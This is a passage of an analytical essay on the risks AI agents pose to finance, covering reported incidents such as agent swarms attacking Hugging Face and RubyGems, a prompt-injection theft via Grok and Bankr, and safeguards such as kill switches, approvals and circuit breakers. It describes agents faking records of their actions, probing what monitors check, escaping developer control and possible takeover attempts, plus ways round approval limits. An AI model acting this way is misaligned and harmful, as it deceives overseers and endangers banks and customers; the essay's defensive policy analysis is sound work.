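2. It runs in many more copies.
3. There may be no human who can call it off.
4. It would do things that seriously harm the economy.

The Hugging Face attack supports the claim about capability, because it was driven mainly by a research model that no outsider could have used. A better model can help an attacker more than better timing, since small improvements add up over a long attack. In a ten-step intrusion, a model with an 80% chance of success at each step completes all ten in about 11% of attempts, while a model with a 90% chance does so in about 35%. The stronger model succeeds more than three times as often, whereas good timing in the payments simulation increased the impact by only half.

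These success rates are invented, and the lead they represent is temporary. If open models are four to eight months behind, as Breeden estimates, a developer's system will be the first able to do a certain kind of damage by accident, but many attackers may be able to do the same damage deliberately within a year.

The two cases also differ in the number of agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in its July test. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that there could soon be billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. Large numbers of agents can divide up the work, but they need a lot of computing power, which the developer can cut off. They should also be easier to notice, although OpenAI was slow to do so. According to IBTimes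 UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), it detected unusual activity on 19 July, which was a week after the attack had wound down.

Experts disagree most about whether humans could lose the ability to stop a system. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of new technologies, suggests that a system could find ways to run on computers outside its developer's control. "So now there's no one to turn you off," he says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls this "completely unrealistic" because the best models need massive data centres, of which there are few. He would find it more realistic with evidence that such models could copy themselves to other systems. Air and colleagues' experiment provides some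 evidence, but with a much smaller model and on machines the researchers had left poorly defended.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that swarms are easier to restrain than traditional botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. A botnet costs little to run, whereas a developer can monitor a commercial model and cut it off, and anyone who runs an open model has to pay for computing. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". These restraints are weaker if agents steal their computing, as Aguirre fears.

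For now, a developer could probably switch off its own system once it knew of the problem, but it might hesitate if many banks were using the same model. Most firms in the Cambridge survey use OpenAI's models, so cutting off one of those models everywhere could interrupt services at many firms at once. Deliberate misuse always begins with a human who could call it off, but this helps only if the authorities can find that person and either make a deal with them or arrest them.

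The premise about economic harm has the least support. OpenAI's agents did little economic damage, and an agent that only needs a high score has no reason to keep banks closed for weeks. Christiano replies that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempt to take power would, except mainly that the agents lacked the ambition and didn't see humans as obstacles. He thinks a swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Such an attempt would do enormous economic damage, but nobody knows how likely agents are to develop the two missing traits, which are what would turn a break-in into a catastrophe.

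On present evidence, a hostile state seems more likely than an uncontrolled system to do lasting economic damage in the next year or so. Such damage takes persistence and a good understanding of the financial system's weaknesses, and no uncontrolled agent is known to have used either against a bank. This judgement would change if developers' systems began to survive on other people's computers.

### Amodei's botnet

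Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known prediction of large economic damage from loss of control. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he argues that the Hugging Face attack was easy to dismiss because it did little harm, but that a more capable swarm with "a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO issues biggest AI warning yet*).

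Amodei worries that a swarm of that kind may be only 6 to 12 months away from seizing "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $200 billion would be about 37 times what the CrowdStrike outage cost America's largest companies, by Parametrix's estimate.

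The period Amodei names runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to check the prediction. He says he worries about what a swarm could do, which is a weaker claim than forecasting that one will do it. As Sabin points out, he gives few details of how it would happen, and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. Critics have dismissed earlier industry warnings as hype, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), but Amodei was asking for limits on his own company as well as its rivals.

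Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it is made up of many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, thinks swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. His scenario is more plausible, and it would be enough to hurt an economy. The faulty update from a single supplier, CrowdStrike, disrupted airlines and banks.

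### Schneier's unnoticed hacks

In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes people who hack AI systems, people who use AI to hack other systems, and AI systems that hack by themselves without malice. He calls the last kind "the weirdest and potentially the most destabilizing".

Schneier defines a hack as something that a system's rules permit but its designers neither expected nor wanted, such as a tax loophole. His example of how an AI system might find a hack is based on Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. An AI system told to maximise performance and pass the tests might arrive at the same cheat, and its programmers would see only that the engine performed well. He thinks this is worse than deliberately using AI to find loopholes, because people might never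 learn that it had happened.

Finance suits this kind of hacking. In *When AIs Start Hacking* (Schneier on Security), Schneier argues that ambiguity gives most human systems some protection for now, but that financial systems are closer to a set of precise, digital rules. They are also lucrative, and in *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (Schneier on Security, 2022) he expects them to be among the first real systems affected.

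Suppose a bank tells an agent to raise profits while obeying the rules on how much of its own money the bank must hold against losses. The agent finds a mix of contracts that counts as safe under the rules but loses heavily when house prices fall. Many other banks use similar agents and end up with similar contracts. The regulator sees full compliance until prices fall, and then all these banks are in trouble at the same time.

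The example is realistic, because bankers found ways round such rules without AI before the 2008 crisis. The losses would also be large, widespread and long-lasting, which few attackers could achieve. However, Schneier's examples of AI hacks come mostly from simulations, and no known financial weakness has arisen in this way. A deliberate loophole could also go unnoticed, because a bank that had asked for it would have every reason to keep quiet.

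### Cases that fit neither side neatly

If a trader tells an agent only to earn money and it learns to spoof, as one did in a simulated exchange, this is accidental misbehaviour because nobody wanted manipulation. The trader could have stopped it by examining the orders, and the broker or the exchange could have blocked them. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that financial firms' usual checks suit models that stay the same after testing. An agent that keeps learning could pass every test and begin to spoof months later.

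The case changes if a colleague mentions that the agent cancels nearly all its largest orders, and the trader suspects spoofing but likes the profits and doesn't check the logs. The trader still hasn't asked for manipulation, but is now willing to benefit from it and could stop the agent at any time. The trader's suspicion makes the case closer to deliberate misuse than to an accident. Knight Capital's staff also overlooked warnings in their email, but they didn't suspect a problem.

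The theft at Bankr in May 2026 is a real example of a hijacked agent. Bankr is a service whose AI agent trades cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions. The service automatically created a wallet for every X account that interacted with it, including the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Grok's wallet held a digital membership token that gave it wider powers to transfer money. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that the thief had sent the token to the wallet.

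A thief got Grok to decode a hidden message ordering a money transfer and repeat it publicly. Bankr's agent then carried out the order. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* puts the loss at about $200,000, while Il Foglio says $175,000.

Only the thief wanted the theft to happen. Bankr was best placed to prevent it, because an older version of its agent had ignored Grok's replies to guard against this kind of theft, but the latest version lacked that protection. Who owned the money is less clear. Bankr's developer told reporters that whoever runs an X account controls its wallet, and that neither Bankr's nor xAI's staff controlled Grok's wallet. The wallet may therefore have had no human owner watching it. The developer said 80% of the money was returned.

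A criminal's agent can also go further than the criminal intended. Suppose an extortionist sends an agent to attack one regional bank, but the agent finds it easier to break into a company that processes payments for forty banks, and does so. The extortionist wanted one ransom and may be alarmed by the attention of several governments. The attack on the regional bank was deliberate misuse, but nobody intended the attack on the payment company.

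The extortionist could try to stop the agent, perhaps with no more success than Summer Yue had at first. The developer could stop the agent if the model ran on the developer's servers, and the payments company might be able to block it. If all three failed, the criminal would have lost control of the agent, just as a developer can. This could be worse than deliberate misuse or loss of control alone, because a person would have directed the agent to target a bank and nobody could call it off once the job was done.

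### Why outsiders can't tell the cases apart

On 11 May 2026, hundreds of malicious packages appeared on RubyGems, which distributes software written in the programming language Ruby. A member of its security team called this "a major malicious attack", and RubyGems stopped accepting new users for several days. The packages puzzled researchers because they collected documents that were already public on British local government websites.

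Four months later, a non-profit called the Nightingale Collective traced the packages to OpenAI's agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. The agents had also fetched files by the same methods as the agents that took over an obscure German wiki, and OpenAI had acknowledged that those agents were its own. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they were carrying out "benign tasks".

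Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that one agent had labelled its own program a "malicious crawler". An investigator who took that label at face value would have looked for a criminal. Willison adds that OpenAI apparently hadn't told RubyGems about the attack, so the company had either failed to find it in its own logs or found it and kept quiet.

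People can also suspect agents that weren't involved. In November 2026 outages hit Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, repeated a contact's suggestion that "superintelligence" might be responsible, although he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to ordinary faults, including a software bug at JPMorgan.

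Sometimes it is unclear whether anyone hijacked an agent. On 19 May Bankr disclosed that an attacker had accessed 14 users' wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) gives two explanations. One security expert thought the attacker had again exploited the link between Grok and Bankr's agent. But a victim saw no sign that anyone had logged in to his account and suspected the thief had obtained his private keys some other way. If he was right, this may have been an ordinary theft.

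Four kinds of evidence would usually settle the matter.

| Evidence | Deliberate misuse | Hijacked agent | Accidental misbehaviour | Collective harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The operator asks for the harm | The operator's are harmless, but an outsider has added others | Harmless | Harmless at every firm |
| Logs | The agent carries out the plan | The agent changes course after reading the outsider's text | The agent arrives at the harmful method itself | Each agent does what it was set to do |
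| Trading positions | The operator bet on the damage beforehand | The outsider did | Nobody bet on it beforehand | Many firms held similar positions |
| Money flows | To the operator | To the outsider | The firm gains or loses by its own trades | No common destination |

An attacker could make this evidence misleading. An operator can write harmless instructions for the record and then keep only the agents that do damage. If the model runs on the operator's own machines, as Kimsuky's do, investigators may never see the instructions. Logs are only as reliable as the system that keeps them, and OpenAI's agents faked some records of their own actions. An exchange's record of orders is harder for an agent to alter.

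Trading positions are also ambiguous evidence, because many honest investors bet against a weak bank. A large position opened just before an attack is much more suspicious than one that has been open for a year. A hostile state might hold no position, which would make its attack look like an accident.

After an attack on a market, investigators would probably get the trading records first. The SEC charged Mark Jakob six days after the Emulex hoax, but linking the RubyGems attack to OpenAI took four months. While the source of an attack is unknown, governments could draw dangerous conclusions. An American company's AI agents were collecting British government documents through a hacked service, and if the documents had been secret, British officials might reasonably have suspected foreign spies.

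### What the law says about intent

American law mostly judges manipulation by what a person meant to do. The Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures such as the E-Mini, describes spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". To prove the older offence of price manipulation, the authorities must show that a trader could influence the price, made it artificial and specifically intended to do so. For shares, the Securities Exchange Act bans trades that move a price if their purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Broader bans on fraud apply in both markets, and courts have generally accepted recklessness, meaning disregard of an obvious danger, as enough to violate them.

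Programmers can be important witnesses to intent. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing after the programmer who had built his software testified about what Coscia had wanted it to do. If an agent learned to spoof by itself, there would be no such witness, and a trader who had asked only for profit would have a good defence against a spoofing charge.

A trader who suspects spoofing but doesn't check is in a weaker legal position. Under the American doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Firms can also be liable without intent to manipulate. Knight Capital was fined for its poor controls, although nobody had accused it of intending the trades.

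The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation gives more weight to effects. Its definition of manipulation includes trading that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trading that is likely to hold a price at an artificial level. It explicitly mentions algorithmic strategies. This part of the definition doesn't require intent, although traders can defend themselves by showing that they had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. Spreading false news counts as manipulation if the person knew, or should have known, that it was misleading.

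A regulator could therefore act more easily against an accidental spoofer in Frankfurt than in Chicago. Intent still matters for the most serious penalties in Europe, because a separate directive requires EU countries to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a 2021 article by the legal scholar Alessio Azzutti and others for the concern that autonomous trading agents don't fit rules designed around human intent and accountability. In *AI Trading and the Limits of EU Law Enforcement in Deterring Market Manipulation* (2022), Azzutti proposes a definition of manipulation based on harm, several layers of liability, and private "bounty hunters" to help regulators enforce the rules.

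A definition based on harm would remove the need to look for a state of mind in software. Operators would also gain nothing by staying ignorant of what their agents do. But honest trades can cause harm too. The fund company whose sales contributed to the Flash Crash was trying to protect its investments, and punishing it for the effect might discourage others from selling when they need to.

Penalties also work differently on people and on agents. A fund manager may fear prison, but a learning agent responds to a fine only if its training takes the fine into account. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Martínez-Miranda and others that did this, using reinforcement learning to work out when spoofing was worthwhile under different penalties and trading costs. For most agents, the law has to deter the people who train and deploy them.

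Commentators disagree about which of those people should pay. AI as Normal Technology argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, while Il Foglio complains that European rules already concentrate on the model's provider and neglect what happens between an agent and the people who give it instructions. The Bankr theft shows why both the model and the handling of instructions matter. Grok repeated a hidden order that it should have ignored, and Bankr's agent treated a public post as permission to move money. If a court blamed only the model's developer, Bankr would have less reason to restore the protection it had dropped.

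## Which safeguards work against which danger

An operator who sets an agent to crash a bank's shares won't press its kill switch or make it wait for approval. The operator's safeguards can therefore limit hijacking and accidents, but only other people can stop deliberate misuse by the operator. The ratings in this table are judgements, since nobody has publicly tested most of these safeguards against AI agents in a real market.

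| Safeguard (and who holds it) | Deliberate misuse | Hijacked agent | Accidental misbehaviour | Collective harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions (operator) | None | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Human approval (operator) | None | Good for large payments | Good for large payments | Some, by slowing agents down |
| Kill switch (operator) | None | Good once someone notices | Good once someone notices | Weak, and can make it worse |
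| Order limits (broker) | Some, but an attacker can use several brokers | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Trading pauses (exchange) | Some, against sudden falls | Some, against sudden falls | Some, against sudden falls | Good against sudden falls, weak against slower ones |
| Identity checks (bank or broker) | Some | Weak if the agent is genuine | Weak | None |
| Read-only access (bank or broker) | Some | Strong | Strong | Some, against bank runs |
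| Surveillance (exchange, regulator) | Good, but mostly afterwards | Good, but mostly afterwards | Good, but mostly afterwards | Some, as an early warning |
| Backups and recovery (bank) | Good for lost records | Good for lost records | Good for lost records | None |
| Refusals and monitoring (developer) | Some, but little for open-weight models | Some | Some | None |
| Restricted access (developer) | Gains some months | None | None | None |
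| Investigation and sanctions (state) | Good against criminals, weaker against states | Good against the outsider | Weak | None |

### Permissions and approvals inside a firm

The simplest protection is to give an agent little it could misuse. If an agent controls an account with €5,000 and cannot borrow, the account can lose at most €5,000, however cleverly an outsider manipulates the agent. This works only if separate software enforces the limit, because an outsider could get a model to ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

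The Financial Stability Board's draft international guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published in June, offers firms a voluntary "menu" of 12 practices. Four cover management of the whole organisation, six cover individual uses of AI, and two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers. Reuters (2026) reports that the draft suggested limits on what agents can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount. According to Certavixx Technologies, which commented on the draft, it also includes an identifier for each agent, lists of prohibited actions, dual authorisation for financial transactions, audit trails and kill switches.

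The Financial Stability Board published its final text on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person. The Board also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Board as saying that firms need to check agents repeatedly, because new tools or prompts may change what an agent can do.

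An approval rule that checks only the size of each payment is easy to get round. Suppose a company's agent needs approval for any payment above €10,000. An outsider who hijacks the agent could make it send 500 payments of €9,900, or almost €5 million, without approval. The company also needs a limit on the daily total.

How well approval works also depends on the reviewer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, issued guidance for its examiners on 4 November 2026. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports the OCC's warning that having someone just click "approve" doesn't count as real oversight. Reviewers need enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking*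 (2026). They also need time. If a proper check takes two minutes, one person can do 30 an hour, but an agent that submits 300 requests an hour leaves only 12 seconds for each. Even a careful reviewer can fall for a good deception, as Fideuram's chairman did.

In guidance that creates no new requirements, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could be stricter where an agent's failure or misuse would have more serious consequences. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Knight Capital's losses support this, since very simple code caused them. Examiners may also consider whether a bank can reverse an agent's actions when they judge the risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

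### Kill switches

A kill switch has to work without the agent's cooperation, unlike the messages that Summer Yue sent from her phone. In a bank, ending the program may not be enough. Stephen T, who commented as an individual on the Financial Stability Board's draft, argues that the bank must also cancel the credentials and open sessions of the agent and any other agents it has given work to. Stephen T also asks for a time limit on shutting an agent down and for regular practice in doing so.

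Stopping an agent suddenly can also do damage. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes a warning that taking an agent offline while it is processing payments, with nothing to replace it, causes an incident of its own. The suggested alternative is to slow the agent down, then restrict it, then put a person in charge, and stop it completely only as a last resort. A trading agent may buy shares and sell futures so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. If the firm stops it between the two trades, the firm is left with a bet it never meant to make.

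According to Stephen T, a survey asked 230 American banking professionals which AI risk their institution was least prepared for. About 34% chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators. American Banker's headline figure of 72% adds the two together, so it is not the share of banks without a kill switch. Tomolia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that American regulators now ask about kill switches in routine bank examinations.

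A kill switch that protects one firm can harm the market, as trading firms' automatic pauses did in the Flash Crash. If hundreds of firms stopped their agents in response to the same signal, liquidity could disappear in the same way.

### Order limits and the attacker's short position

American brokers must check each order before it reaches an exchange and block any that would exceed the customer's preset credit limit or that appears to be a mistake. A working limit of this kind would have stopped Knight's faulty trades early, and it would restrain a learning agent equally well.

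It works less well on an attacker with several brokers. The attacker in the earlier example, who wanted to short €120 million of Arden Bank's shares, could short €10 million through each of 12 brokers, and no single broker would see anything unusual. Regulators can see more, because in the European Union a short seller must report a position to the regulator when it reaches 0.1% of a company's share capital, and disclose it publicly at 0.5%. If Arden were worth €4 billion, the attacker's position would be 3%.

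A criminal could ignore the rule or divide the position among accomplices, but both would leave evidence for investigators who compare brokers' records. This surveillance helps identify and punish attackers, and perhaps deters some, but it would rarely stop an attack that lasts only minutes.

### How an exchange pauses trading

An exchange can stop a fall in prices without knowing who caused it. For individual American shares, the main circuit breaker is called Limit Up-Limit Down, which the exchanges introduced in 2013 in response to the Flash Crash. For a share in a large company, it works as follows:

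1. A central data service calculates the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, say $100.
2. The service sets limits 5% below and above that average, at $95 and $105. Exchanges must prevent trades outside these limits.
3. If sellers drive the price down until the lowest price anyone asks is $95, a 15-second countdown begins.
4. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues.
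5. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share declares a pause of at least five minutes, which applies on every exchange.
6. The listing exchange collects buy and sell orders during the pause, then reopens trading at the price that matches the most shares.

The limits are 10% for most smaller companies and wider for very cheap shares. For large companies, they double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

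Because the limits follow a moving average, they can miss a gradual fall. If a $100 share falls by $1 a minute, it costs $85 after 15 minutes. The average of the last five minutes is then about $87.50, which puts the lower limit near $83, so trading continues despite the 15% loss. The crash that followed the fake headline in Wang and Saxena's simulation failed to trigger a pause for the same reason.

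A separate rule stops all American share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. Trading stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day if it reaches 20%. The first two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and the index didn't go on to fall 13% on any of them. This fits the idea that pauses calm a market, though nobody knows what would have happened without them.

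Critics object that halts can cause the rush to sell they are supposed to prevent, because traders who expect a halt try to get out first. China's experience in January 2016 supports them. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after 7%. On 7 January the market reached the first limit within a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, prices reached the second limit within a minute or two, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency, so the rule was probably not the only cause. But the two limits were so close together, closer than the American ones, that anyone still holding shares after the first pause had good reason to hurry.

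Many separate pauses can also confuse a market. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused individual securities almost 1,300 times. Most of the pauses were in funds that hold baskets of shares, which traders struggled to value when some of those shares weren't trading. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause. These cases are a reason to design halts better rather than abolish them, since in 2010 shares without such limits traded for one cent.

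Trading pauses also affect attackers differently. A short seller who spreads a false rumour needs to buy the shares back before anyone denies it, and cannot do so during a pause. An attacker who wants to cause fear might welcome a pause, because it makes the news.

### The Bank of England's question

A market-wide version of these controls is under study in Britain. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule.

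The Bank of England is researching herding with the German central bank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. In their Project Logos, agents that run on language models trade in a simulated market, which should help show which features of an agent's design lead it to sell when others do. Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed and pointed to its tests and scenario analysis, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

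A switch that stopped all trading would be a circuit breaker with a different trigger. A switch for AI agents alone would be new, but the exchange would have to know which orders came from agents. European Union rules already require firms to mark orders that algorithms generate, so honest firms could probably mark their agents' orders too, but an attacker would have no reason to. Switching off agents would also stop those that were buying, so it would help only if the agents as a group were selling heavily.

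Breeden also asked whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. For example, a developer or fund might reduce an agent's reward in training whenever it sold into a falling market. This could make herding less likely from the start, but a fund whose agent held back would lose money if its rivals' agents kept selling. Funds would therefore probably not do this unless a regulator required them all to.

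### Customers' agents at the bank

Banks have moved faster than regulators on agents that act for customers. By October 2026 several large American banks and brokers were blocking them. JPMorgan doesn't let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials, and agents with access to some of a customer's data can't send money or pay bills, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Citigroup allows limited read-only access through approved providers. The brokerage Charles Schwab is planning connections that would let agents look up balances but not move money, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

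The main problem, which Barr raised, is that a bank can't reliably verify an agent that logs in with a customer's password. Industry groups are working on ways for agents to identify themselves, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. For instance, an agent could have its own credential that states whom it acts for and what it may do. The bank could then cancel that credential without locking the customer out.

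Such a credential would stop an impostor but not a hijacked agent, which would still have a valid credential while following an outsider's orders. Read-only access prevents fraudulent payments in both cases because the agent can't make any payments, but it could still leak a customer's financial details.

Read-only access could also slow a bank run, because a person has to make each withdrawal. The effect might be small, since a customer whose agent sends a warning could move the money by phone in under a minute. But some customers would be asleep or decide to wait, and the delay could give the bank time to borrow.

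Blocking agents deprives honest customers of a useful service, even if their agents have never made a mistake. There is also little evidence of harm. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports of agents acting beyond their instructions don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Schwab's chief executive said the company blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because agents could move idle cash to accounts that pay more interest, as Business Today points out.

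A bank could reduce this burden by letting identified agents make small payments to people the customer has paid before, and asking the customer about any other payment. It would still need to settle who pays for an agent's mistake. Foveal Risk Advisory, a consultancy that commented on the Financial Stability Board's draft, says the draft doesn't settle this because its practice on human oversight covers only the agents that a firm runs itself.

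### Restoring payments and records

Safeguards can also limit how long the damage lasts. If a bank can restore its systems in a day, an attack on its payments is much less likely to leave other firms unable to pay staff and suppliers. The bank can recover without knowing whether a criminal, a hijacked agent or an accident caused the failure, which investigators may need months to establish.

Breeden suggests that regulators consider whether important firms should have completely separate systems to switch to, or be able to rebuild compromised ones quickly from empty machines. Another possibility is for one bank to take over another's basic services during a disruption. She cites Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022, as an example.

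Many American banks store a protected copy of their customers' account records each night through a scheme called Sheltered Harbor. The copy would help if an attacker deleted records, but it would help less if records had been changed unnoticed for months.

These safeguards do not restore money that a bank has lost in bad trades, or bring back frightened depositors. Separate systems are also expensive, and a bank that pays for them protects other banks as well as itself, so banks left to decide for themselves will probably spend too little on them.

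### What developers can withhold

A developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, watch accounts for suspicious activity and restrict who can use its strongest models. Refusals work better against hacking than against market manipulation, because a request to break into a bank's payment system is plainly suspicious, while a request to sell 5,000 shares is not, even if it is part of a scheme. An operator can also split the scheme between agents, with one writing alarming posts and another selling shares, so that neither request reveals much.

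Monitoring can find patterns across many requests, which is how Anthropic caught the spying group GTG-1002, though only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. A developer would find a trading scheme harder to recognise, because it doesn't see the accounts in which the operator has bet on a fall in prices.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the main example of restricted access in 2026. In September OpenAI said it was the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers. This gives defenders a chance to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool, but a bank outside the group has to defend itself with a weaker model.

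Limits on customers' access don't prevent accidents in the developer's own tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A developer needs other safeguards for those tests, such as systems with no route to the internet and a monitor that can stop the agents.

These safeguards have little effect on open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals and no developer monitors how the models are used. Restricting a closed model therefore helps mainly during the months before open models match its abilities. After that, the remaining controls are those run by banks, exchanges and the companies that rent out computing power.

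### Investigators, sanctions and shared intelligence

States can punish attackers, not just block them as a bank or developer can, but their ability to do so depends heavily on where the attacker lives. Swiss police arrested Vladislav Klyushin, who had traded on stolen company news, when he arrived for a skiing holiday in 2021. If he had stayed in Russia, he would probably never have faced an American court. The United States returned him to Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024, less than a year after he was sentenced.

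Sanctions can make stolen money harder to spend, for instance by banning companies from dealing with services that launder it. They have less effect on a government already under sanctions than on one whose country has large investments abroad and so has more to lose. North Korea's hackers, for example, have kept stealing cryptocurrency despite years of heavy sanctions.

Sharing intelligence could help before an attack as well as after it, because a bank that reports an intrusion early gives others time to look for the same weakness. Breeden notes that in June 2026 G7 leaders asked their cyber expert group to improve information sharing on advanced AI. The Atlantic Council has proposed a Financial AI Fusion Cell, a team that would combine information from several organisations. It would probably be most useful if AI developers took part, since a victim may hold the record of an attack while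 a developer holds the logs needed to explain it, as was probably true of RubyGems and OpenAI. Developers and banks might hesitate to join if they feared that regulators would use what they shared to punish them.

### Defensive agents

Some proposals use AI for defence. The Atlantic Council argues that attacks will move too fast for people, so defensive AI must also be able to act by itself, within limits set by allied institutions. This AI would send out probes to reveal an opponent's intentions before a crisis spreads. A less ambitious proposal is to have AI systems monitor a bank's other agents. The Financial Stability Board's June draft points banks towards this because people can't watch so many agents continuously, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

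One objection to defensive agents is that they bring the same risks as other agents. An outsider could hijack one, and one that can block payments would be a valuable target. If many banks bought the same product, one mistake could make them all freeze payments at once. OpenAI's agents also showed that a monitored system may try to work out what its monitor checks.

False alarms are another danger. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. A defensive agent that catches 95 of the fraudulent payments but blocks one in 10,000 legitimate ones would block about 1,000 legitimate payments a day, more than nine in ten of all the payments it stopped. In a panic, when unusual payments are common, it would block more legitimate payments, and customers who couldn't reach their money might conclude that the bank was failing.

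Defenders will probably need some automation to keep up with attackers, but these problems are a reason to limit what their agents can do. An agent that could only delay a suspicious payment for ten minutes and alert staff would do little damage if it made a mistake or an outsider took control of it, whereas one that could trade or probe a foreign government's systems could start the crisis it was supposed to prevent.
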